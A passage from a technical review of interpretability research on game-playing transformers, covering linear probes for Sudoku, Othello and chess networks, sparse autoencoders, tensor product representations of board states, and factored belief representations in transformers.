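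Kniazev and Fijalkow explain the weak cell probes slightly differently, noting that a digit can be present in a cell's row, column and box while the cell itself is empty. But their cell probes could not answer "empty", so confusing one digit with another probably matters more. The digit in a filled cell is always present in all three of its groups, and usually few other digits are. A linear probe could therefore get most cells right without any separate record of their contents.

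Such a record would be of little use to the network anyway. Once a 7 is on the grid, it matters mainly because it rules out other 7s, and the group facts cover that. The network does need information about which cells are full, but none of the three families of probes tests for it.

The probe directions themselves support this account. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose that, for a given digit, each of the 27 groups has its own direction of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. If the candidate direction for a cell is minus the sum of its three group directions, its length is $\sqrt{3}$, and two cells that share $n$ groups have a cosine similarity of

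$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{3}} = \frac{n}{3}$$

Two different cells can share at most two groups, so their similarity should be 0, 0.33 or 0.67. At layer 6, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about −0.02 for pairs that share no group, 0.33 for pairs that share one, and 0.65 for pairs that share two.

They also tested whether the network uses these directions. For 300 puzzles, they took the activation at the end of the clues and another from the next step, after the program had placed a digit. They copied into the earlier activation the later one's components along the digit's row, column and box directions. This marks the digit as already present, so the network should no longer predict that placement. Its top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

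That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same edit at the earliest layer also changed 99% of predictions, even though the group probes work properly only from layer 4. Almost any edit of this kind apparently changes the top prediction. The drop in the original placement's score is more informative. That score averaged 16.8 before the softmax, and edits lowered it by 9 to 15 points at the first three layers tested and by 24 to 25 at the next two. In those two layers, about three quarters of the new top predictions were legal on the original grid, so the edit did not simply scramble the network's output.

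A good variable can look like a bad one if the probe's cut-off between "present" and "absent" doesn't suit the data. When the researchers applied the same probes to later steps in the traces without retraining them, the share of exact matches fell towards zero. The cut-off had been set on grids that contained only the clues, and it no longer suited grids that were nearly full. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen "present" case above a randomly chosen "absent" one. In the middle layers it stayed at about 1.0 to the end of the puzzle, so the probes' directions still separated the two cases almost perfectly.

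Other parts of the network follow the same groups. Many attention heads in the middle layers concentrate on particular boxes, rows or columns, or on a strip of three boxes. They lower the scores of digits already there and raise the scores of absent ones. When the researchers replaced a head's output with its average, the scores of illegal placements in its region rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points, while those in comparable regions fell slightly.

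The last layer, however, works cell by cell. Its MLP contains 91 neurons that each fire when a particular cell has only one candidate left, and every cell has at least one such neuron. On average, a neuron adds 3 points to all nine digits in its cell, and earlier layers have already ranked the right digit first in 98.8% of cases. So the most useful way to divide the grid changes as the network moves from checking constraints to choosing a cell.

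### A variable for what has just changed

OthelloGPT stores which discs the latest move flipped, although this information is not part of the current board. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect these flips on each square. Most discs do not flip on a given move, so they reported F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. The score rose from 74.8 at the first point they measured to 97.1 at the sixth, then dipped slightly.

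Nanda and colleagues had not expected this result. A person replaying a game would update the board with each move's flips, but a transformer would need another layer for each update. A 60-move game would take about 60 layers, and OthelloGPT has eight, so it cannot compute the board this way. Nanda and colleagues regard the flips as a clue to how the network does compute it, but they do not work out the method.

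To test whether the network uses this variable, they picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. The predictions had 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

This does not prove that the flips are a separate variable, because every disc that has just flipped is also "yours". The probe's "flipped" direction may therefore contain some of the "yours" direction, and subtracting the "flipped" direction may work partly by changing who owns the disc.

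### Finding variables without labels

In all these experiments, a person decided what to look for. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to search for variables without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a long list of features, most of them zero at any one time, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

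Here $f$ is the list of features, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned. Training penalises both the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and the total size of the features, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each activation from a few features. Researchers then look for what makes each feature active.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 of these on Karvonen's 8-layer chess network and as many on OthelloGPT. Each turned an activation of 512 numbers into 4,096 or 8,192 features. They used two measures to compare the features with simple facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Coverage finds the feature with the highest F1 score for each fact and averages those scores. Board reconstruction combines features by counting a fact as true if any active feature was at least 95% precise for it on a separate set of games. The scores below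 are the best they obtained.

| Measure | Autoencoder, random network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Another table in their paper gives lower scores for the chess autoencoders, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, but the order is the same. Together the features contain most of the information about the board, though few correspond to the contents of a single square. Many respond to a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. This feature has high precision because both pieces are there whenever it is active. But it is inactive on boards that have only one of them, so its recall and coverage score are low.

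The penalty on features encourages such combinations. If two pieces often appear together, one feature for the pair can incur a smaller penalty than a separate feature for each. Davis and colleagues' autoencoders had 12,288 features for each layer of their chess network, but on average only about 14 were active at a time. A chess board can hold up to 32 pieces, so there were often too few active features for each piece to have its own. Linear probes trained on these features classified at most 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for probes on the original activations.

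The autoencoder results confirmed one earlier choice of labels. Karvonen and colleagues report that the autoencoders' interpretable features are usually defined relative to the player to move, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned", even though the autoencoders were not trained to use that perspective.

Features found inside a network can also suggest variables that no one has probed for, though these need checking. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports features in layers 2 to 4 of an Othello network that seemed to mark stable discs, which no later move can flip. The features varied across training runs with different random seeds, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that they may instead represent simpler patterns at edges and corners.

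The stability labels are also doubtful. As described, the rule counts any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, whatever their colours. A white disc beside a black corner disc would therefore count as stable, even though black can flip it by playing on its other side. So a feature that matches these labels matches nearness to corners and edges at least as well as it matches true stability.

### One set of variables for several games

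The contents of the squares might be suitable variables for Othello only because of its particular rules. *MetaOthello* tests this with networks trained on an equal mix of standard Othello and one of three altered games. In the first, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. In the second, enclosed discs leave the board instead of flipping, and players may place a disc next to any of their own. The third keeps the standard rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

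The researchers trained separate mine, yours and empty probes for each game in a two-game mixture and compared the two sets of directions. They also looked for the rotation of the whole activation space that best aligned one game's directions with the other's.

| Game mixed with standard Othello | Cosine similarity | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outermost discs flip | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
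| Enclosed discs leave the board | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Scrambled tokens | about 0.03 | 0.98 |

A rotation in 512 dimensions has so much freedom that even shuffled probes reached 0.68, but all three games scored higher. In the first two altered games, editing the board with standard Othello's directions changed the network's moves nearly as well as editing it with the games' own directions. With the scrambled tokens, the network appears to keep the same arrangement of variables in a different orientation.

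The sharing is limited where the rules conflict. The same list of moves can be legal in two games but lead to different boards. In the network that also learned the outermost-discs game, the two sets of directions differed most on the squares where the boards most often differ. By the last layer, how often the boards differed at a square accounted for 95% of the variation across squares in how much the directions differed. The directions for "empty" remained nearly identical because a move fills its square permanently in both games.

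When the altered rules let discs leave the board, only about 19 of 20 million random games played under them would still be legal in standard Othello after ten moves. On longer sequences that are legal in both games, layer 5 probes were about 99% accurate for the standard board, but accuracy fell to 67% for the altered game's board. Sequences legal in both games were so rare in training that representing both boards would have helped the network little, and it mostly represented the standard one.

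For these networks, the state should also include a variable for which game is being played. In the mixture with the outermost-discs game, a probe could estimate the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy from layer 5 onwards. In the first four layers, it did no better than a probe that saw only the list of moves. After openings that were legal in both games, some next moves were legal in only one. Of the probability that the network gave to those moves, 48% went to standard Othello's. Editing the parts of the network that represent the game raised this share to 68% in one direction and lowered it to 1% in the other.

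## What structure do the separate probe directions share?

A linear probe for OthelloGPT yields 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a value (mine, yours or empty). Together they recover the board state almost perfectly, but a list of directions doesn't show that "D5 mine" and "D5 yours" concern the same square, or that "D5 mine" and "E5 mine" both concern discs of the player about to move. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller set of parts, some for squares and some for values, that would account for all 192 directions.

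If a network had one vector for each square and one for each value, and represented a board by their sum, the sum would not record which value belonged to which square. My disc on D5 and yours on E5 would give D5 + mine + E5 + yours, the same sum as your disc on D5 and mine on E5. Cognitive scientists call the need to record these pairings the binding problem. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", which contain the same words.

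### Roles, fillers and outer products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a solution based on multiplication. He was responding to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks could not adequately represent structured objects such as sentences. In his scheme, a structure consists of roles (its slots) and fillers (whatever occupies them), and every role and every filler has its own vector. The outer product of two vectors is a table that contains each number of one multiplied by each number of the other. It binds a filler to a role, and the sum of these tables represents the whole structure. For a board, this gives

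$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^\top$$

where $r_s$ is the vector for square $s$ and $f_{y(s)}$ is the vector for the value on that square. This is a tensor product representation.

A board with two squares, left and right, is small enough to work through by hand. Each square holds a disc that is either mine or yours, and the vectors are

$$r_{\text{left}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad r_{\text{right}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad f_{\text{mine}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad f_{\text{yours}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

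If the left disc is mine and the right one is yours, the binding matrix is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.6\\0.8&-0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.6&0.4\\0.8&-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the discs gives a different matrix, with 1.6 and −0.4 in the top row and 0.8 and 0.8 in the bottom row. The two boards can now be told apart, even though they use the same four vectors.

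Recovering a filler from the matrix is called unbinding. For the left square, this takes a vector whose dot product is 1 with $r_{\text{left}}$ and 0 with $r_{\text{right}}$. The vector (1, −0.75) meets both conditions. Multiplying it by $B$ means taking the top row minus 0.75 times the bottom row:

$$(1.6,\ 0.4) - 0.75\,(0.8,\ -0.8) = (1,\ 1) = f_{\text{mine}}$$

For the right square, the unbinding vector is (0, 1.25), and the result is (1, −1), which represents "yours". Smolensky proved that exact unbinding is possible if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. For that to hold, each role vector must have at least as many numbers as there are roles.

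A simpler method uses the role vector itself for unbinding. On the toy board, $r_{\text{left}}$ picks out the top row, (1.6, 0.4), which equals $f_{\text{mine}} + 0.6\,f_{\text{yours}}$. The second term is interference from the right square, whose role vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $r_{\text{left}}$. The readout is still correct, because the top row's dot product is 2.0 with $f_{\text{mine}}$ and only 1.2 with $f_{\text{yours}}$. More squares, or more similar role vectors, would add more interference. This scheme therefore has no hard limit on capacity, but errors accumulate gradually as more roles share the same dimensions.

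### An earlier test on recurrent networks

Smolensky offered his scheme as a way to design representations. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary networks learn it through training. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. An encoder converted a sequence of up to six digits into a single vector, and a decoder produced an output sequence from that vector. They then fitted role vectors, filler vectors and a final linear map so that the sum of outer products, after the linear map, matched the encoder's vectors as closely as possible.

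To judge the fit, they gave the artificial vectors to the original decoder without retraining it and counted how often it still produced the right sequence, a measure they call substitution accuracy. A researcher has to choose the roles beforehand, and the 2018 study compared six options. The table gives the results for four of them on networks trained for different tasks.

| Task | Position from the left | Position from the right | Both positions | No positions |
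|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the digits | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse them | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternate between the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sort them | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Roles that combine both positions can imitate either of the simpler kinds, so their high scores partly reflect that flexibility. The other columns show that networks trained to copy encoded positions mainly from the left, while networks trained to reverse encoded them from the right. For sorting, which doesn't depend on the original order, a representation without positions did almost as well as any other.

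The method had less success elsewhere. None of the six options fitted networks that read and wrote in both directions. McCoy and colleagues also tested four models that encode English sentences, and found that a bag of words fitted almost as well as word positions or grammatical trees on most measures. They suggest that the models' training tasks may not have depended much on sentence structure.

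### A probe built from squares and values

This earlier method goes from labels to activations. Lee and colleagues go in the opposite direction, as probes do, and try to recover the labels from OthelloGPT's activations. Their probe has three sets of weights, which it learns together: a vector for each of the 64 squares, a vector for each of the three values, and a linear map $M$ that turns an activation $h$ into a binding matrix. The score for value $c$ on square $s$ is

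$$B = M(h), \qquad \ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c$$

The rest works as in an ordinary factored probe. The labels are player-relative, so the same value vectors serve on both players' turns.

The researchers can vary the length of the vectors. Accuracy after layer 7 reached 99%, about the same as for linear probes, when each square's vector had 52 numbers and each value's vector had two. All the information about the board then has to pass through a 52 × 2 matrix, which has 104 numbers.

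A second version of the probe also splits the squares into rows and columns. It has eight row vectors $u_i$, eight column vectors $v_j$ and the same three value vectors. The map now produces a three-dimensional array $T$ in place of the matrix, and the score for the square in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies all the parts together:

$$\ell_{ij,c} = \sum_{a,b,k} T_{abk}\; u_{i,a}\; v_{j,b}\; f_{c,k}$$

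Both versions use fewer weights than the linear probe. Almost all of their weights are in the map from the activation, and very few are in the vectors.

| Probe | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 192 × 512 | 98,304 |
| Squares (size 52) and values (size 2) | 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 | 56,582 |
| Rows and columns (size 8 each) and values (size 2) | 8 × 8 + 8 × 8 + 3 × 2 + 8 × 8 × 2 × 512 | 65,670 |

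A linear probe could get most of this saving without any shared structure, by dropping one redundant direction per square. Adding the same amount to all three of a square's scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter, and each square needs two independent directions instead of three. (For the same reason, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* removed two directions per square when it tested whether the network kept a second copy of the board.) A linear probe with two directions per square would have 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 weights. Compared with that, the probe with 52 numbers per square saves about 14%.

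The same reasoning explains why each value vector needs more than one number. If each of the three values had only one, its score would be that number multiplied by some amount that depends on the square. The value with the largest number would score highest when that amount is positive, and the value with the smallest number when it is negative, so the middle value could never score highest. When Lee and colleagues plotted the value vectors, one axis separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated mine from yours.

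### Recovering the linear directions

The new probe is still linear in the activation. Each entry of the binding matrix is a weighted sum $B_{ab} = m_{ab} \cdot h$, so the score for a square and a value equals $\tilde{w}_{s,c} \cdot h$, with

$$\tilde{w}_{s,c} = \sum_{a,b} r_{s,a}\, f_{c,b}\; m_{ab}$$

Lee and colleagues call these the probe's effective directions. The probe cannot decode anything that an ordinary linear probe cannot, but it can show whether 192 directions built from shared parts work as well as 192 independent ones.

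The researchers compared the effective directions with those of linear probes they had trained separately, after subtracting the average of the directions, since a shared offset doesn't affect the softmax. With 64 numbers per square vector, the match was nearly perfect for every square and value. This result is trivial, because each of the 64 squares can have a vector with a single 1 and 63 zeros, which picks out one row of the binding matrix. Every square then has its own two directions in $M$, and the probe is an ordinary linear probe written differently. The same applies to the row-and-column probe in the table, because eight numbers are enough to give each of the eight rows its own coordinate. Lee and colleagues found that its row vectors were almost perpendicular, which is consistent with this.

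With fewer than 64 numbers per square, the square vectors have to overlap, which makes the comparison more informative. At 56, the similarity to the linear directions remained high. Lee and colleagues infer that the linear directions may be projections of a more structured representation.

A mild compression like this could succeed without any such structure, however. Imagine a network in which the directions for different squares have nothing in common. Suppose also that the contents of the squares are independent and the three values equally frequent. If 64 vectors of length 1 are spread evenly through 52 dimensions, the squares of one vector's dot products with all 64 add up to 64/52. The vector's product with itself accounts for 1 of this, so the leakage from the other 63 squares has a typical size of

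$$\sqrt{\frac{64}{52} - 1} \approx 0.48$$

compared with 1 for the correct value. With the value vectors 120 degrees apart, leakage of this size would change only about 1% of the answers. By the same reasoning, squeezing unrelated directions into 56 dimensions would leave them with a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{56/64} \approx 0.94$ to the originals. Real boards are less random than this, but the estimate suggests that neither 99% accuracy nor a close match is strong evidence for shared parts.

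One of Lee and colleagues' own experiments supports this. They made artificial activations by giving every combination of square and value its own random vector and adding the 64 vectors for each board. These vectors share nothing by design, but the new kind of probe still reached 99% on these activations.

The researchers also compared their probe with a plain compression method, truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD takes the table of 192 linear directions and finds the closest table in which every direction is a weighted sum of $k$ vectors. This requires $k \times (192 + 512)$ weights, so $k = 80$ roughly matches their probe's total. Accuracy was only 85% at $k = 80$, and reaching 99% required $k = 120$, with about one and a half times as many weights. They conclude that their probe found more than a low-rank table.

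The comparison favours the factored probe in two ways. First, with equal numbers of weights, the SVD version reduces the activation to 80 dimensions and the factored probe reduces it to 104. For the imaginary network above, a reduction to 80 dimensions would give an accuracy of about 89%, close to the 85% measured on the real network. Second, the SVD version only approximates already-trained weights, whereas the factored probe is trained directly to classify squares. A linear probe trained from the start with 104 dimensions would be a better test of whether the split into squares and values helps.

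### A map of the board in the square vectors

The probe has no information about which squares are next to each other, and it could classify squares just as well if its square vectors didn't reflect the layout of the board. If the vectors do reflect the layout, that is more informative than the probe's accuracy.

Lee and colleagues looked for this in the version with 52 numbers per square. For each square, they took as many of the closest square vectors as the square has neighbours on the board, which is eight in the middle, five on an edge and three in a corner. About 60% of these vectors belonged to true neighbours, while random choices would give about 11%. Most of the others belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal.

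They repeated the analysis on two baseline probes. One was trained on the artificial activations described above, which combine real boards with random vectors, and the other on boards where the contents of each square were chosen independently at random. Both probes were 99% accurate on their own data, but their closest vectors included many more unrelated squares.

The researchers also grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart the two squares are, so D5 and D6 fall in the same group as A1 and A2. They then used each group's average cosine similarity to predict the similarity of each pair in the group. The R² score is the share of the variation in similarity that these predictions account for.

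| Probe trained on | R² |
|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Real boards, random vectors | 0.24 |
| Random boards | 0.03 |

Random boards score at chance level, since sorting 2,016 unrelated numbers into 63 groups gives an average R² of about 0.03. The probe's shape therefore does not create the map. Real boards raise the score even when the vectors are random, probably because nearby squares often hold discs of the same colour. If a probe must let some square vectors overlap, it loses least by overlapping those of squares whose contents tend to agree. The rise from 0.24 to 0.54 must come from OthelloGPT's activations.

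The probe's readings do not determine these similarities. On the toy board, one could replace $r_{\text{right}} = (0.6, 0.8)$ with (0, 1) and adjust the map $M$ to compensate. Every score would stay the same, but the similarity between the two squares would fall from 0.6 to 0. Lee and colleagues note that factorisations of this kind are not unique. The baseline probes have the same freedom, so the comparison with them is still somewhat informative, but the exact layout depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions training finds.

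The directions of an ordinary linear probe do not have this freedom, but they also form a map of the board. In an appendix to their 2022 study, Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted their probes' directions on three of these axes, and the resulting shape resembled the board. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) repeated this with the linear, player-relative probes of Nanda and colleagues and got a clearer picture with only two axes. Directions for adjacent squares lay next to each other, and the rows and columns formed roughly straight lines. Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with an ordinary program, which could store neighbouring squares at unrelated memory addresses and work out their positions by rule.

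They caution that they did not test whether the network uses the arrangement, and that Li and colleagues had found a weaker, more jumbled version of it in probes trained on random projections of the moves. The spatial pattern may therefore come partly from the data and the method. The 0.24 that Lee and colleagues measured for random vectors is consistent with this.

### Editing the binding matrix

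Because the board is a sum of outer products, changing one square means exchanging one of them. To change the contents of square $s$, Lee and colleagues compute

$$\Delta B = r_s\,(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^\top$$

On the toy board, changing the right disc from yours to mine gives

$$\Delta B = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1.2\\0&1.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B + \Delta B = \begin{pmatrix}1.6&1.6\\0.8&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

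which is the matrix for a board where both discs are mine. The change then has to go back into the network. A mathematical tool called the pseudo-inverse of $M$ finds the smallest change in the activation that would alter the binding matrix in the required way. The researchers scaled this change and added it to the activation at the latest move, in every layer. To edit several squares, they added up the changes for each square first.

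The researchers tested the edits on 1,000 positions from games outside the training data. In each position, they picked an occupied square at random and either gave its disc to the other player or removed it. They used only edits that changed the set of legal moves. A move counted as predicted if the network gave it a probability above 1%. Each illegal move the network predicted and each legal move it failed to predict counted as an error. The average number of errors was close to zero, even when the researchers changed several squares at once.

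The directions that the probe finds influence the network's moves. But edits with ordinary linear directions also brought the errors close to zero, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the version with shared parts. The procedure was also lenient for every method, because for each test position the researchers tried ten strengths between 0.25 and 2.5 for every edited square, in all combinations. If the reported errors are those of the best combination, a single fixed strength would probably do worse.

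### What would show that the parts are shared

Lee and colleagues claim only that the linear directions can be factorised in this way. They do not claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and values, and they leave the connection to the network's own mechanisms for later work. They also point out that a researcher has to know what structure to look for before training such a probe. Accuracy is a poor guide to that choice, since the probe with a vector for each square and the probe with rows and columns both work.

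Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, ran a stricter test on other networks by fitting a single tensor product representation to each. Some were recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers, and others were language models reading sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". From each fit they calculated linear probes without training them. They undid the final linear map, unbound the role they wanted, such as the first number or the subject, and compared the result with the filler vectors. All the probes for one network therefore use the same filler vectors, whichever role they read. The calculated probes were about as accurate as trained ones and did badly at the same positions.

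A good fit can be trivial here too if the vectors are long enough. In their editing experiments, Zhang and McCoy used 128 numbers for each of 82 words and 4 numbers for each of three roles, which leaves room for an independent direction for every pair of word and role. So they also fitted the representation with some pairs left out, and it still worked for those pairs. McCoy and colleagues did the same in their 2026 study. The word "scientist" never appeared as a subject in the sentences they used for fitting, but their method correctly predicted the network's representation of sentences with "scientist" as the subject. Independent directions could not do this, because the direction for "scientist" as an object would not determine the direction for "scientist" as a subject.

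The same test would work for Othello. A researcher could remove the D5 label from every training example in which D5 is "mine". The probe would then have to learn the square from examples where D5 is "yours" or "empty", and the value "mine" from the other 63 squares. If it recognised "D5 mine" in new games, it would have constructed that direction from the shared parts without a labelled example.

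## Why would a network store the parts of a state separately?

Lee and colleagues designed their probe to split OthelloGPT's directions into squares and values, so it cannot show whether the network itself stores the squares separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) work out what a network has to track to predict tokens that come from several hidden processes at once. They calculate how many dimensions this takes if the network stores the processes together and how many if it stores them separately, then count the dimensions that trained networks use.

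### Beliefs about hidden states

Tokens often give only partial evidence about the state behind them, so the best a predictor can do is assign a probability to each possible state. These probabilities make up its belief. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, give the example of a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, starting anywhere in the cycle. Suppose the first token is a 1. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the belief is 2/3 that a random bit comes next and 1/3 that a 0 does. If the second token is also a 1, that token must be the random bit, and the predictor is then certain that a 0 comes next.

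A belief over three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it varies in only two dimensions and can be drawn as a point in a triangle. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a transformer trained on a three-state process called Mess3. A linear map from its final activations recovered the points in the triangle.

### Multiplying dimensions or adding them

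Now suppose that several processes run side by side, and that part $n$ has a belief made of $d_n$ numbers. A joint representation has a number for every combination of states, while a factored one has a separate belief for each part. They vary in

$$\Big(\prod_n d_n\Big) - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_n (d_n - 1)$$

dimensions respectively.

| Parts | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with three states each | 8 | 4 |
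| Five, with three states each | 242 | 10 |
| 64 squares, with three values each | about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ | 128 |

OthelloGPT's residual stream has 512 dimensions, which is enough for a factored representation of the board but far too few for a joint one.

Shai and colleagues also expect each part to have its own subspace, a set of directions perpendicular to those of every other part. Changing the belief about one part would then leave the beliefs about the others unchanged. Their "factored world hypothesis" is that transformers tend towards this arrangement even when a joint representation would predict better.

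### When separate beliefs lose nothing

Separate beliefs about the parts are enough if the probability of every combination is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Shai and colleagues prove that a belief of this form keeps that form as long as the parts are conditionally independent given the observed token. Conditional independence here means that, once the token is known, the rule for updating one part does not involve the hidden state of any other.

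For two parts, let $p(a)$ and $q(b)$ be the current beliefs, and let $T_1^x(a,a')$ and $T_2^x(b,b')$ be the two parts' rules for moving to new states $a'$ and $b'$ when the token is $x$. The new joint belief, before rescaling, is

$$\sum_{a,b} p(a)\,q(b)\,T_1^x(a,a')\,T_2^x(b,b') = \Big(\sum_a p(a)\,T_1^x(a,a')\Big)\Big(\sum_b q(b)\,T_2^x(b,b')\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the product of two beliefs, each updated without using the other. The parts can still influence each other through the tokens, because each rule may depend on the visible token.

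A ball in one of two boxes, with equal chance, shows what happens when the belief is not a product.

| Left box | Right box | Full belief | Product of separate readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ball | Empty | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Empty | Ball | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Empty | Empty | 0 | 1/4 |

Each separate reading is correct, since each box has a 1/2 chance of holding the ball, but their product puts probability 1/4 on both boxes holding it. If someone opens the left box and finds it empty, the full belief puts probability 1 on the ball being in the right box, while the separate belief about the right box stays at 1/2. The factored code has lost the one bit of information that links the boxes. A better probe could not recover it, because the code would be the same if a separate coin toss had decided whether to fill each box.

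In the coin-toss version, a token can also create such a link. The belief starts as a product of separate beliefs about each box. The message "exactly one box holds a ball" then makes the boxes dependent, because updating the belief about each box separately can't have the same effect. The message "the left box is empty" changes only the belief about the left box.

The loss may be worth accepting. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) studies programs that track a process using a compact approximation of the true belief. It shows that, under certain conditions, the process shrinks old errors, so the total error stays bounded even if the program approximates at every step. In the paper's monitoring task, the approximation made inference orders of magnitude faster with little loss of accuracy.

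### Five processes behind 432 tokens

Shai and colleagues tested their hypothesis with five processes, three of them Mess3. The other two were of a kind called Bloch Walk, whose belief also varies in two dimensions, although no finite set of ordinary hidden states can generate it. At each step a Mess3 process emits one of three symbols and a Bloch Walk one of four. The researchers combined the five symbols $z_1$ to $z_5$ into a single token number:

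$$x = z_1 + 3z_2 + 9z_3 + 27z_4 + 108z_5$$

Each combination of symbols from the five processes becomes one token. For instance, the symbols 2, 1, 0, 3 and 1 become token 194. There are 432 tokens, and their vectors start out random, so the vectors don't initially encode that tokens 193 and 194 differ only in their first symbol, or that there are five processes.

The main network was a transformer with 4 layers and 120 dimensions, trained to predict the next token in eight-token sequences. Linear regression on its activations recovered all five beliefs. This result does not yet favour the factored account. The belief about each part is a sum of joint probabilities, so a linear factored probe can also recover it from a network that stores its state jointly.

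The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations after the last layer distinguishes a factored representation from a joint one. The theory predicts 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one. During training, the number fell from about 100 and levelled off at 11. That network had only 120 dimensions and could not have reached 135, so the more important result is that networks with up to 480 dimensions also settled near the factored prediction. Longer sequences, of 33 and 101 tokens, made little difference.

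To find each part's subspace, the researchers fixed the symbols of four processes and varied those of the fifth. They subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting, which left only the variation due to the fifth process. If the five subspaces share no directions, their dimensions should add up to the dimension of the space they span together. At the start of training, the sum was far larger than this combined dimension, but by the end the sum was 14 and the combined dimension was 12.

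This comparison alone does not show that the subspaces are perpendicular, since two lines at a 10-degree angle also span two dimensions. The researchers therefore measured the angles with a score that runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 when one contains the other. Over training, the score dropped markedly for all ten pairs of processes, though only along each process's two main directions. A belief needs only two directions here, and these two captured most of its geometry.

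The parts are already separate in the learned token vectors, before any layer has acted. These vectors vary appreciably in only about 12 dimensions, which matches a total of two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process.

In another experiment, the processes formed a chain. The first ran by itself, and the symbol each process emitted determined which version of the rules the next one followed. The processes were no longer independent, but they were still conditionally independent, because each token reveals all five symbols. The dimension again fell to about 10. In a chain, it is not possible to fix four processes while varying the fifth, so the evidence for separate storage here comes mainly from the dimension count.

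The way the tokens are built may explain some of this preference. When the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer's output layer computes weighted sums and then applies a softmax, which turns sums into products. The output layer can therefore use five separate sets of scores directly, whereas joint probabilities would need further processing. Text tokens generally don't have this structure.

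### Factoring first and adding dimensions later

The researchers then broke conditional independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. The replacements are not marked, so a predictor's beliefs about the five processes become linked. If later tokens support a token's evidence about one process, that token was probably genuine, and its evidence about the other four should count for more.

At every replacement rate tested, from 0.1% to 50%, the dimension first fell to about 10 within a few hundred training steps, then grew slowly as the networks learned to use the links between processes. Up to a rate of 5%, the final result differed only slightly from the noiseless case. Even at 50%, the spread of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

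Shai and colleagues take the early fall as evidence of an inductive bias, a built-in preference for factored solutions. The abstract of the later conference version of *Transformers learn factored representations* drops that phrase and reports only that networks gradually add dimensions to recover accuracy. The more cautious wording fits the data better, since the separate beliefs account for much of what can be predicted and training might find them first only because they reduce the loss fastest.

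The effect also appears outside transformers. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions gave nearly the same result, but one with 64 dimensions used about 16, and LSTMs, which are more elaborate recurrent networks, also spread their variance across more dimensions. The initial weights may matter too, since Ray and colleagues report that this kind of low-dimensional geometry appears most cleanly when the weights start out small.

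### Applying the theory to Othello

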